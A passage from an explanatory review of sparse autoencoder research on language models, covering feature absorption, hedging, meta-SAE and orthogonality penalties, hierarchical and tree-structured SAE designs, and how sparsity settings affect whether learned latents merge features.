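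The penalty's gradient is largest when the squared reconstruction error equals σ²/2 and zero when the reconstruction is perfect, so the penalty does not push hardest on the directions that are easiest to reconstruct. With σ² = 1 and directions of length one, it pushes hardest on directions that are about half shared, which was roughly the level of the average GPT-2 latent in the earlier experiments.

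Levinson's main test used layer 20 of GPT-2 Large. The SAE had 20,480 latents with an average of 64 active per token, and the meta-SAE had 1,800 with 8 active per decoder direction. Levinson trained a version for each combination of three penalty weights and three values of σ², on 100 million tokens each, and compared them with an SAE trained alone.

The main measure was co-occurrence, the correlation between two latents' firing. It is 0 if they fire independently and 1 if they always fire together. For example, if two latents each fire on 10 of 100 tokens and fire together on 5 of them, the correlation is 0.44. Levinson averaged its absolute value over all 209 million or so pairs of latents, on the theory that latents that blend several features will be weakly correlated with many others. The results for σ² = 1 were:

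| Penalty weight λ₂ | Change in co-occurrence | Change in reconstruction error | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SAE alone) | – | – | about 2.5% |
| 0.1 | −3.8% | +3.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | −7.5% | +9.3% | 3.1% |
| 1.0 | +2.8% | +19.6% | 3.5% |

The last column shows how much GPT-2 Large's loss rises when it predicts text from the reconstructions instead of its own activations. At the best setting, λ₂ = 0.3, the penalty raised this figure from 2.5% to 3.1%. The difference is small compared with the model's total loss, but it makes the rise caused by the SAE about a quarter larger.

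The 7.5% fall in co-occurrence depends heavily on which SAE is used as the baseline. The original SAE trained alone had an average of 0.00227, and the best jointly trained one had about 0.00210. Levinson also trained four more SAEs alone to measure variation between runs, and these averaged 0.00215. Against that average, the fall is only about 2%, and the other eight combinations of settings did worse than the average SAE trained alone. The four runs differed by only about 0.00001, which suggests the remaining 2% may be real but also makes the original baseline look unusually high. The very small p-value Levinson reports doesn't settle this, because it comes from comparing millions of pairs within two SAEs, not many separately trained SAEs.

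Levinson also tested interpretability automatically. A language model described each latent, then used the description to tell a real example of text that activates the latent from an altered one. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. The average rose 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248. But when Levinson matched each latent in the jointly trained SAE to its closest counterpart in the other, only 51.6% of the pairs improved. The typical latent was therefore hardly easier to describe, and the average must have risen mostly because the gains in some pairs were larger than the losses in others.

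The method failed at λ₂ = 1, where co-occurrence rose for all three values of σ² and reconstruction error grew by 13% to 20%. Levinson thinks a penalty this strong separates directions even when their overlap reflects real structure in the data. The effect grows steadily with λ₂ only up to 0.3, although the paper states the trend without that limit.

The results for Gemma 2 9B, a larger model from Google, are provisional. Levinson compared settings using SAEs that had trained on only 75 million tokens and had not converged. Changes in co-occurrence were small and mixed, and λ₂ = 1 failed again. Only the setting that worked best on GPT-2 Large clearly improved interpretability, by 8.6% in a sample of about 1,000 latents. After another 300 million tokens of training, the jointly trained SAE increased Gemma's loss by 2.5%, compared with 2.2% for the SAE trained alone. But Gemma's loss with unmodified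 activations was 7.12, about twice that of GPT-2 Large, even though Gemma is a far stronger model. Their different vocabularies affect the loss per token but would not normally explain such a large gap. The set-up may be faulty, so the Gemma figures deserve little weight until someone repeats the test.

### Does removing shared structure help a hierarchy?

In a simple family of features, the penalty is lower for the faithful dictionary than for one in which the children have absorbed the parent. Suppose the family has one parent and four children, the meta-SAE has one meta-latent available for it, and σ² = 1. With absorption, a meta-latent for p reconstructs all of the parent's direction and half of each child's. The penalties are 1 for the parent and 0.61 for each child, an average of 0.69. In the faithful dictionary, the meta-latent can reconstruct one of the five directions but no part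 of the others, so the average is 0.49. The penalty therefore pushes the child latents' directions away from the parent's component, and the parent latent then has to fire on the children's tokens to keep the reconstruction accurate.

An SAE can also lower the penalty by splitting latents further, and Levinson's examples look more like this. In GPT-2 Large, the SAE trained alone had one latent for the word "too", while the jointly trained SAE had one for "too" as in "too hot" and another for "too" as in "me too". This split seems right because the meanings differ. But the jointly trained SAE also lost the general latent for "let", replacing it with three that cover invitations ("let's go"), changes of topic ("let me now turn to") and permission.

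The new latents weren't consistently easier to describe either. The original "too" latent scored 0.73 on the interpretability test, while its replacements scored 0.68 and 0.17. Levinson argues that the changes are real separations because each old latent fires together with several new ones, but ordinary feature splitting would produce the same pattern. Levinson did not run an absorption test, which could show whether general latents had become more reliable.

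Before Levinson's experiment, researchers had discussed a similar idea in comments on the absorption paper. One suggested training an SAE against a meta-SAE so that the latent for "lion" would lose its "starts with L" component. Another replied that this would commit even more strongly to a single, sparse decomposition, when the data may need several levels. If the penalty worked perfectly, it would also remove the evidence that connects specific latents to general ones. In the "talk" example, the shared meta-latent is the evidence that the separate latents belong together.

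Orthogonality penalties serve the same purpose without a second SAE by pushing decoder directions towards right angles. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a penalty to the loss equal to a weight times the sum of the squared dot products between decoder directions. A pair at right angles adds nothing to the sum, while a parent and an absorbing child with a cosine of 0.71 add 0.5. OrtSAE, by Korznikov and colleagues, instead penalises high cosine similarity within subsets of the dictionary, according to Levinson.

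Levinson argues that a meta-SAE is more sensitive to meaning than a penalty that treats all pairs alike, but did not compare the two kinds of penalty in an experiment. A meta-SAE can detect overlap that no single pair reveals. For example, a direction made of equal parts of four perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.5 with each, yet a meta-SAE with those four as meta-latents can reconstruct it completely.

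*C²R* (2026) reduces overlap without either kind, by adding a training term that encourages latents to behave consistently across samples. Its SAEs overlapped much less than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs and slightly less than OrtSAE, measured by each latent's highest cosine similarity to any other latent, averaged over all latents. They also had the lowest absorption, so reducing overlap is at least compatible with keeping general latents intact.

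The angle between two features also depends on how one measures it. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's basic units as directions that are nearly perpendicular after a rescaling of the space calculated from the dictionary. If a dictionary contains only two directions in a plane, with a cosine of 0.8 between them, this rescaling makes them exactly perpendicular, whereas an ordinary orthogonality penalty would push them apart.

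Overlap between a parent latent and its child suggests absorption, but siblings such as "apple" and "banana" may overlap because the model represents them similarly. The matching-pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) is therefore designed to keep different levels of a hierarchy close to perpendicular while tolerating overlap within a level. A penalty on overlap between every pair of latents, or on every component that a meta-SAE can find, would also push siblings apart.

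*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) avoids this problem among specific latents by applying its penalty only to top-level ones. The penalty pushes each top-level latent's encoder row to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of the other top-level latents, to discourage duplicates such as two general latents for "dog". The specific latents below them can still overlap. A penalty like this needs an SAE that, unlike a flat dictionary, separates top-level latents from specific ones.

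## How can general and specific features be linked explicitly?

A Matryoshka SAE does not record which specific latents refine which general ones, so Bussmann and colleagues had to infer the links after training. Other researchers have designed SAEs that store the links or use them to influence which latents can fire.

### A small dictionary inside each general latent

The hierarchical SAE in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* is based on a finding by Park and colleagues about how language models represent categories. A category such as "dog" has a direction that separates dogs from everything else, and a subspace of only a few dimensions in which each breed is a point on a geometric shape. The vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector that distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

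The SAE has the same two parts. Its top level is an ordinary TopK dictionary with latents such as "dog", and each of these latents has a tiny SAE of its own for details such as breeds. The reconstruction of an activation x is

x̂ = sum over active top-level latents j of [ zⱼ dⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼ x) ]

The first term, zⱼ dⱼ, is a latent's usual contribution. To compute the second, the matrix Vⱼ first reduces x from 2,304 numbers to 4. The tiny SAE then keeps only the strongest of its 16 sub-latents, and Uⱼ turns the result back into 2,304 numbers. A larger version uses 64 sub-latents and 8 dimensions. The tiny SAE runs only when its top-level latent is active, so the "corgi" sub-latent cannot fire unless the "dog" latent is active.

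The training loss includes the error of the full reconstruction plus one-tenth of the error of the reconstruction from the top level alone. Without this second term, the top-level feature "dog" could serve only to turn on its sub-dictionary, and its direction would mean nothing by itself.

Running so few of the tiny SAEs saves a lot of compute. With about 16,000 top-level latents, the top-level encoder needs roughly 37 million multiplications per token, and the tiny SAEs of the 32 active latents add about 0.6 million. A flat encoder with the same total of 272,000 latents would need about 630 million. It does not save memory, because Uⱼ and Vⱼ together hold four times as many numbers as the top-level latent's own encoder row and decoder direction.

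The researchers trained the SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. It explained more variance than flat TopK SAEs and preserved Gemma's predictions better. The version with 64 sub-latents matched a flat SAE that needed four times the compute. But each of the 32 active top-level latents can add a sub-latent, so up to 64 latents contribute to a reconstruction, compared with 32 in the flat SAE. Some of the improvement may come from these extra latents, which a comparison with a flat SAE with 64 active latents could test.

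Absorption on the first-letter test was lower than in the flat SAEs and rose more slowly with width. It did not disappear, because the design protects a latent only from absorption by its own sub-latents. If "short" has its own top-level latent, that latent can still fire in place of the one for "starts with S".

The top-level latents also varied less between languages. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. English and French shared an average of 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in the flat one. For French and Spanish, the figures were 5.1 and 4.4. The gains were similar for the other language pairs. Translations do not always end with the same word, which probably lowers the figures for both SAEs.

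The published examples include plausible families of latents. A "marriage" latent fires on the Hindi word "Shaadi" as well as on English words, and has sub-latents for engagement and divorce. A latent for question words has sub-latents for "what", "where" and "who". Other families are looser, such as the one that places "Stanford" under "Bay Area", which is its location rather than a broader category. A sub-latent may therefore represent part of its parent's concept, or something people mention alongside it. The researchers gave hundreds of examples but did not measure what share of the links make sense.

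### Picking latents one at a time

The encoder of the matching-pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* picks the best-scoring latent, subtracts its contribution from the activation and scores the whole dictionary again against what remains. An ordinary encoder scores every latent against the same activation.

Suppose "fruit" has a direction of length one, perpendicular to the directions for "apple" and "banana", which have length one and a cosine of 0.8 with each other. An activation contains "fruit" at strength 3 and "apple" at strength 2. Its squared length is 13. The first two steps are:

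| Step | Score for "fruit" | Score for "apple" | Score for "banana" | Latent chosen | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.6 | Fruit | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | Apple | 0 |

Each score is the dot product of a latent's direction with the remaining vector. The chosen latent's score becomes its activation, and the squared error falls by the square of that score. After the second step, the score for "banana" is zero because its 1.6 came entirely from its overlap with "apple". Picking latents in sequence therefore lets siblings overlap without firing together. An ordinary encoder whose rows matched these decoder directions would also give "banana" 1.6, and if three latents could be active, it might include "banana" by mistake.

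After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the latent just chosen. It need not be perpendicular to the latents chosen earlier, although the researchers found that it was usually close to perpendicular to them. Another step can never increase the error, so users can change the number of active latents after training. The drawback is that 32 steps require 32 rounds of scoring.

A test of the method used artificial data with 20 concepts, including 11 parents, three of which had three children each. The overlap between siblings varied across settings, and each setting was run ten times. When the overlap was low, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs kept the similarity between siblings but showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE separated parents from children but gave siblings negative overlaps that were absent from the data. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both relationships. At high overlap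 it also made errors, and eventually it kept parents and children apart only by losing the similarity between siblings.

The nested loss itself can produce those negative overlaps. Suppose a parent p always appears with exactly one of three equally common, perpendicular children, c₁, c₂ and c₃. A short prefix that contains only the parent latent has the lowest error if that latent points along p + (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/3. The latent for the first child must then supply (2c₁ − c₂ − c₃)/3, which adds the rest of c₁ and removes the unwanted parts of the other two. Any two child latents therefore have a cosine of −0.5. The full reconstruction is still perfect, so the loss does not penalize these overlaps.

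The artificial data suited matching pursuit because the researchers gave it the structure they designed the method for, with parents and children at right angles and siblings that overlap. They say they wanted to test that assumption about concepts, not to propose a better SAE for every purpose. On four image models, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more variance than the others with the same number of active latents. In CLIP, it also found more latents that respond to both pictures and captions. Its dictionary had more overlap than the others, but the latents it used together on one input overlapped less.

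Good reconstruction does not guarantee good general latents. In the fruit example, suppose the dictionary also contained a latent for the whole combination, 3 parts "fruit" to 2 parts "apple". Its score would be √13, or about 3.6, so the encoder would choose it before "fruit" and reconstruct the input exactly. Matching pursuit therefore favors an absorbing latent if training produces one. This may be why matching-pursuit SAEs recovered features poorly in *SynthSAEBench*.

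The order of selection also doesn't reliably show which latent is the parent of which. In the example, "fruit" was selected first because it was stronger. If "apple" had been stronger, it would have been selected first. The SAE doesn't record a parent for any latent, so researchers still have to infer the links from which latents fire together.

### Making the child depend on its parent

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, give each latent a stored parent and use it as a gate. The latents sit in two or four levels. A latent's parent can be in any earlier level, or it can be an imaginary root that is always active, which leaves the latent free to fire by itself. For all other latents,

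child's final activation = child's own activation if the parent is active, and 0 otherwise

If "starts with S" is the parent of "short", it can no longer be inactive when "short" fires. But the gate only requires the parent's activation to be above zero, so the parent could fire at 0.01 and leave "short" to supply almost all of the "starts with S" direction. The training loss discourages this because, like the Matryoshka loss, it sums the errors of the cumulative reconstructions.

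The gate can also prevent a latent from learning, because a latent with an unsuitable parent may never fire. Cao and colleagues therefore move inactive latents to new parents during training. For each potential parent, they keep a running total of the reconstruction error on the inputs where it fires. A high total means that the parent fires often, that the model reconstructs those inputs poorly, or both, so the parent probably has room for more children.

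The method divides each parent's total equally among its children and tries to make the smallest share as large as possible. If three parents have totals of 12, 7 and 2, and there are five children to place, the best arrangement gives three children to the first parent and two to the second, for shares of 4 and 3.5. Giving one child to the third parent would lower the smallest share to 2. A simple procedure finds the best arrangement by placing one child at a time with the parent that would give it the largest share.

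Latents move to new parents only after they have been inactive for a long time, usually 10 million tokens. The first reassignment happens after 3,000 training steps, and the intervals between rounds grow to at most 10,000 steps. Halfway through training, any latents still inactive move to the root. In a test with four levels, reassignment reduced the share of inactive latents to almost zero, while 8% of the third level stayed inactive without it. Cao and colleagues still list a high number of inactive latents compared with other SAEs as a limitation of the design.

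Reassignment is not based on meaning. It assigns "short" to a parent with a lot of unexplained error, and the pair makes sense only if later training relates the two. Many links could therefore connect unrelated latents. Researchers who checked only when the latents fire would miss this, because the gate would make every such pair look like a perfect parent and child.

### False parents

Activation coverage is the share of a child latent's firings on which the supposed parent latent also fires. If a "Monday" latent fires 100 times and a "time" latent fires on 98 of those, the coverage is 0.98. Researchers often treat high coverage as evidence that the supposed parent is the child's actual parent.

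Cao and colleagues show two ways this goes wrong. The first involves a "PCA feature", a latent whose direction lies close to the direction of greatest variance in the activations. In one of their four-level Tree SAEs, such a latent fires on 20% of tokens and has no recognisable meaning. It has perfect coverage of many specific latents, but its direction has little in common with the concepts they represent. Its high frequency only partly explains this coverage, since a latent that fired on a random 20% of tokens would cover only about 20% of an unrelated latent's firings.

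The other example has a parent with a clear meaning. A latent in a two-level Tree SAE fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of the latents it covers represent narrower kinds of time expression, including "Monday". A third fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the time latent also fires, but only weakly. Coverage counts weak and strong activations equally, so the political latent looks like another child.

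Their solution is to require a second condition, called the reconstruction condition. The parent and child directions must both point towards the child's concept. Its score is

the smaller of (d* · d_child) and (d* · d_parent)

Here d_child and d_parent are the two decoder directions, and d* is an estimate of the direction that represents the child's concept in the model. The researchers find d* by training a linear probe to detect when the child latent fires, much as Chanin and colleagues trained probes to detect first letters. All three vectors have length one.

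Suppose the concept "Monday" consists equally of a general "time" direction and a perpendicular direction that distinguishes Monday from other times. A parent latent that matches the first direction and a child latent that matches the second each have a cosine of 0.71 with the concept, so the pair scores 0.71. If the child represents a political party instead, the time direction might have a cosine of 0.05 with the party concept, and the pair would score at most 0.05.

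The new condition cannot replace coverage. If the "Monday" latent absorbs "time", its direction matches the full concept perfectly, while the parent's cosine remains 0.71. The pair still scores 0.71 even if the parent never fires on Monday, but coverage would be zero, which would reveal the absorption. Cao and colleagues give another reason to keep both tests. A latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" aligns slightly better with their "Monday" probe than the time latent does, because "Mon" and "Monday" share letters.

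They also argue mathematically that the cumulative loss encourages pairs to meet the reconstruction condition. Suppose a concept of strength 1 has cosine a with the parent latent's direction and cosine b with the child's. If the two directions are perpendicular and both latents fire at the strengths that minimize the error, the error after both levels is 1 − a² − b². Adding the error after the parent alone, 1 − a², gives 2 − 2a² − b².

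| Pair | a | b | Full error only | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent unrelated to the concept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parent and child share the concept | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Parent represents the whole concept | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary loss does not distinguish between these pairs. The cumulative loss penalises the unrelated parent, which supports the argument, but it is lowest when the parent represents the whole concept and the child contributes nothing. Cao and colleagues recognise this possibility. In a real dictionary, a parent with several children cannot point fully at all of their concepts, which should make the middle case more common. But the calculation covers only one pair, so it does not prove that a whole tree will have sensible links.

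### Tests of parent and child pairs

Cao and colleagues compared Tree, Matryoshka, matching-pursuit and TopK SAEs trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, each with 24,576 latents. They sampled 100 parents from the more frequently active half of each dictionary and took up to five children of each. They chose the children by coverage for most SAEs, but tried both coverage and the stored links for Tree SAEs. They counted a pair as correct if the parent and the child were both among the five latents closest to the child's probe.

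Tree SAEs had by far the highest share of correct pairs, whichever way the researchers chose the children. Choosing them by stored links worked slightly better than choosing them by coverage. Some stored pairs still failed the reconstruction condition, so a gate and a cumulative loss do not guarantee a sensible link.

The comparison is only partly circular. The probes are separate from the SAEs, and the loss never uses the probes' directions. Matryoshka SAEs also train on the same kind of cumulative loss, which similarly rewards meeting the reconstruction condition. However, the Tree SAE's gate forces perfect coverage for every stored pair, an advantage no other SAE in the comparison had.

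The method used to find children may also favour Tree SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues measured coverage with an adjustment for how strongly each latent can fire, which should reduce the weight of faint responses such as the time latent's response to "Republican". Cao and colleagues tested four variants of coverage on Tree SAEs, found that counting any response, however faint, worked best, and used that variant for every SAE. Counting should work especially well in a Tree SAE because the gate ensures that a true parent is active whenever its child is. The adjusted variant might find better pairs in a Matryoshka SAE.

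The limit of five latents can also exclude the true parent. Suppose a dictionary has a separate latent for each day of the week and a general latent for time. If the model represents weekdays similarly, enough of the other six days may lie closer to the "Monday" probe than "time" does to push "time" out of the top five, and the pair then counts as wrong. This would particularly affect matching-pursuit SAEs, which allow siblings to overlap. A fairer test would compare the parent with unrelated latents, or use independent judges to assess whether each pair makes sense.

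Storing the tree barely reduced performance on standard tests. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and both did better than TopK SAEs. In smaller dictionaries of about 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs did better than Matryoshka SAEs. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but showed more absorption than even TopK SAEs, as expected from the fruit example.

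Tree SAEs came second on reconstruction, ahead of TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and their reconstructions also gave GPT-2 a lower next-token loss. This is surprising, because a gate restricts which latents can fire together and should make reconstruction harder. Another team should repeat the result before anyone relies on it. In the sparsest version with four levels, 21 of the 32 active latents came from the first and most general level, which held only 1,536 of the 24,576 latents.

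### A forest judged by a language model

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, used a language model to judge a different design, which they call a feature forest. They train four SAEs together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each SAE must reconstruct the whole activation on its own with about 50 active latents. Every 5,000 steps, they assign each latent in a larger SAE a parent, which is the latent in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder row. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent.

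The links mean something different here. In a Tree SAE, "apple" adds detail to "fruit", and both contribute to the same reconstruction. In the forest, "fruit" belongs to a small dictionary and its children belong to a larger one that has to represent the fruit without it. The training loss therefore includes a term for each parent,

0.01 × ‖parent's contribution − sum of its children's contributions‖²

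which encourages the children together to reproduce the parent. Training also swaps some parents for their children during reconstruction, at a rate of 5%. This makes use of feature splitting, which Matryoshka training tries to prevent, and turns the split latents into a map. One tree begins with a latent for time, which divides into daily and longer periods. The daily branch then has separate latents for "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of the day such as morning.

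For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained four separate SAEs of the same sizes and linked their latents afterwards by the same similarity rule. They gave a language model text that strongly activated each latent in a pair and had it classify whether the two had a valid hierarchical relationship. The model classified a larger share of the forest's pairs as valid. Parents and children also fired together more often in the forest. The classifications are better evidence than the firing patterns, because training pushes parents and children to have similar contributions, which should make them fire together whether or not the link is valid.

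Another test counted mismatches with the prediction that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is. The average was 21.3 for the full method, 22.2 without the swaps and 29.7 without the extra loss term, so the loss term reduced mismatches much more than the swaps did. If these are counts per token, which seems likely, 21.3 is still a lot for a level with only about 50 active latents. The design does not prevent a child from firing without its parent.

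The forest kept most of the quality of separate SAEs. For the largest dictionaries, trained on 100 million activations from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| Measure | Forest | Separate SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| Absorption score (higher is better) | 0.922 | 0.844 |
| Sparse probing | 0.873 | 0.855 |
| RAVEL | 0.654 | 0.661 |

The absorption advantage appeared only in the three larger sizes. With 2,048 latents, the separate SAE did slightly better, 0.988 against 0.983. Luo and colleagues were not trying to reduce absorption, so the gain suggests that linking a large dictionary to a smaller one may help in itself. There is no common ranking of the linked designs, because Luo and colleagues did not compare the forest directly with a Matryoshka SAE, and Cao and colleagues tested neither the forest nor the earlier hierarchical SAE.

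### Features with several parents

The Tree SAE, the forest and the hierarchical SAE all allow a latent at most one parent. "Lily" is both a name and a female word, so its latent can be linked to only one of those categories. This need not harm reconstruction, because if the parent is "female words", a separate latent for names can still fire on the same token. But anyone who follows the stored tree from "names" will not find "Lily".

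A gate causes more trouble when a feature's possible parents occur separately. People mention tomatoes in recipes and in gardening advice. If the tomato latent depends on a latent for cooking, it cannot fire on gardening text unless the cooking latent fires there too. The SAE can learn a second tomato latent under "gardening", but then the tree has split one concept into two latents. Moving "tomato" to the root avoids the duplicate but loses the links to both parents. The Bay Area example has the same problem, since "Stanford" could equally belong under "universities".

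Errors also build up along a gated chain. Suppose each latent fires on 95% of the tokens where it should when its parent is active, and the misses are independent. A latent on the fourth level then fires on only about 81% of its tokens (0.95⁴), because its three ancestors must fire too. The forest avoids this problem by having no gates, but its children sometimes fire without their parents.

Cao and colleagues suggest a softer gate to reduce the number of inactive latents. Such a gate might only weaken a child when its parent is inactive, rather than silencing it completely. That could also help "tomato" fire in gardening text, but each child would still be linked to only one parent. Some combinations, such as the chess feature "white knight on f3", have no natural parent.

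Leaving some latents outside the tree is a partial answer, but researchers must choose how many. Luo and colleagues decided in advance that 20% of latents in the forest would have no parent, so that figure is not an estimate of how many of Gemma's features fall outside a hierarchy. They also say it is unclear whether the remaining mismatches between parents and children come from the method or from features that don't form a hierarchy.

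## When does a small dictionary merge features that should stay separate?

Storing links between latents helps only if each general latent represents a single feature, such as "starts with S". A small dictionary has fewer latents than there are features to represent, and its latents tend to pick up pieces of the features that have no latent of their own rather than leave them out. *Feature Hedging* calls this effect feature hedging and describes it in both artificial data and language models.

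### One latent for two features

In this example, the parent p ("starts with S") and the child c ("is the word *short*") are again perpendicular vectors of length one. The child is present in 20% of the cases where the parent is, so the activation is p in 80% of those cases and p + c in the other 20%. The dictionary has one latent and no constant vector b.

If the latent points along a vector u of length one, the best it can do is reproduce the part of x that lies along u. The error is ‖x‖² − (u · x)², so the best u has the largest average (u · x)². That average depends on how often p and c occur, separately and together:

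[[1, 0.2], [0.2, 0.2]]

The 1 is there because p is always present, and each 0.2 because c is present a fifth of the time, always with p. The best u is the top eigenvector of this matrix, the direction the matrix stretches most without turning. It is proportional to p + 0.24c, which lies about 13 degrees from p towards c.

| Direction of the latent | Error on p | Error on p + c | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
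| p | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| p + 0.24c, scaled to length one | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Tilting the latent toward c by a small angle θ (in radians) raises the error on p by about θ² and lowers the error on p + c by about 2θ. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, however rare c is. If c accompanied p in 75% of cases, the best tilt would be about 40 degrees. A sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it contains c.

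*Feature Hedging* reports a trained SAE with one latent and the same 20% rate. The child's component in that latent was about a quarter of the parent's, close to the 0.24 calculated here. It appeared in both the encoder and the decoder, which distinguishes hedging from absorption:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Latents available for p and c | 2 | 1 |
| Parent latent's encoder row | p − c | p + 0.24c |
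| Parent latent's decoder direction | p | p + 0.24c |
| Cause | Sparsity constraint | Reconstruction error |
| Features affected | Parent and child | Any correlated features |
| Worse in | Wide dictionaries | Narrow dictionaries |

Hedging can also occur between features that are not parent and child. When the researchers made two features more likely to occur together, the SAE's single latent still mixed them if the sparsity penalty was weak. A stronger penalty prevented this, because a latent that contains both features also fires when the second occurs alone. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second, and a stronger penalty did not prevent this. With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly in each of these cases.

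### Hedging in short prefixes

The first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the whole activation with few latents, so training pushes it to merge features, as in a narrow SAE. Suppose the parent latent is in the first prefix and the child latent is added in the second. Tilting the parent latent towards the child feature c still improves the first prefix's reconstruction, but it worsens the full dictionary's. When the parent feature p occurs alone, the tilted latent adds a little c, which the child latent cannot remove because latents only add positive amounts of their directions. If both errors count equally and sparsity is ignored, the best tilt is about 7 degrees.

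If the first group learns only from its own error, the tilt returns to 13 degrees. Bussmann and colleagues tried a variant of this kind, and it did worse on sparse probing and loss recovered, possibly in part because of hedging.

The researchers measured hedging in language models by training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 250 million tokens and making two copies of each. They added 64 latents to one copy and trained both for another 250 million tokens. If an old latent's decoder direction contains part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. The hedging score is how much the old latents' decoder directions differ between the two copies along the new latents' directions, minus the same figure for 64 random directions. The score uses only the decoder because, in theory, absorption by a new child latent changes the parent's encoder row but not its decoder direction.

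The tests covered widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging scores were much higher in narrow dictionaries, especially at 4,096 latents and below, and no dictionary scored zero. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty. Part of the trend with width may come from the test itself, since adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by 50% but one of 65,536 by only about 0.1%. The same disturbance would look smaller when averaged over so many more old latents.

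A more direct example comes from adding a single latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent learned to fire on web-page code that loads style sheets. Among the old latents, the one for "rel", an HTML attribute used in such code, lost the most along the new latent's direction. Style sheets are one of several things that "rel" can link to, so this looks like a parent latent losing part of the child feature it had contained.

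### Reweighting the nested loss

Hedging adds some of the child to the parent latent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts some. The researchers therefore tried to make the two cancel by giving each prefix's error its own weight:

β₁‖x − x̂₁‖² + β₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + βₙ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Equal weights give the ordinary Matryoshka loss, and zero weight on every prefix except the full dictionary gives a flat SAE. In the example above, lowering the first prefix's weight from 1 to 0.25 reduces the tilt from 7 degrees to about 3. It also weakens the protection against absorption, and absorption can offset the rest of the tilt in the encoder. Absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged, so a slight tilt should remain in the decoder.

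The researchers tested this on one parent and three children, each present in 15% of the parent's cases. The first prefix held only the parent latent. A flat loss produced absorption, training the first prefix on its own error produced hedging, and a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary. When they changed the children's rates to 2%, 20% and 50%, the best single weight was about 0.17, but it left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. A language model has child features at every frequency, so no single set of weights can suit them all. The researchers suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

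On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents and made each prefix's weight a fixed multiple of the next one's. They trained ten SAEs for each multiple. With a multiple of 0.75, the weights from shortest to longest prefix are 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. This setting beat both equal weights and a flat SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation, and absorption stayed low. Results on spurious correlation removal were better at higher multiples, although the researchers expected this test to agree with targeted probe perturbation, since both switch latents off. Given the doubts about both tests, sparse probing is the better evidence.

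The drawback is that some absorption returns and training puts less pressure on the short prefixes to reconstruct well, which matters to anyone who plans to discard the rest of the dictionary. In the one-latent example, the hedged latent reconstructs better than the clean one, with an average error of 0.15 compared with 0.20.

Nested training still helps despite hedging, at least on artificial data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite being too narrow to hold them all. But stronger correlations between features raised the variance explained while slightly lowering the latents' accuracy as detectors, as expected from hedging. The researchers regard learning clean features in a dictionary that is too narrow as the problem new designs should solve.

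### Too few active latents

Features can also merge when the dictionary has a latent for each of them but the sparsity constraint lets too few latents fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, gave an SAE five latents for five artificial features. Each feature was present on 40% of inputs, so two were present at once on average, and one feature was correlated with the other four. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five correctly. At an L0 of 1.8, training started from the correct solution but moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each picked up part of the correlated one.

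An SAE can lower its reconstruction error by mixing features when it is allowed fewer active latents than there are features present. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, the researchers built a perfect dictionary and allowed it only 5 active latents. Its average squared error was 4.88, while an SAE trained at the same limit reached 2.73. Comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore have favored the SAE that mixed features over the perfect dictionary.

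Too high an L0 also mixed features but left many latents correct, whereas an L0 of 5 distorted every latent. SAEs that began training with too many active latents recovered when the researchers lowered the number to 11, but those that began with too few kept many wrong latents even after the number rose.

The right L0 also depends on width. With 25 latents for the 50 features, the cleanest dictionaries had an L0 near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present at once on average. Some hedging remained even at that L0 because the dictionary was too narrow. A smaller dictionary can therefore reasonably use a lower L0, but an L0 that is too low causes mixing beyond what the narrow width already causes.

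Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Sparse probing performance across more than 100 tasks peaked at an L0 of about 200. Below that, decoder directions overlapped more, as expected if latents mix features. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, so they conclude that most are too sparse. But the first-letter detectors discussed earlier did best at L0s of roughly 25 to 100, so the best value seems to depend on the concept. On Gemma, overlap was also nearly flat over a wide range of L0s, so it is more useful for ruling out very low L0s than for choosing an exact one.

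### The price at which a family collapses

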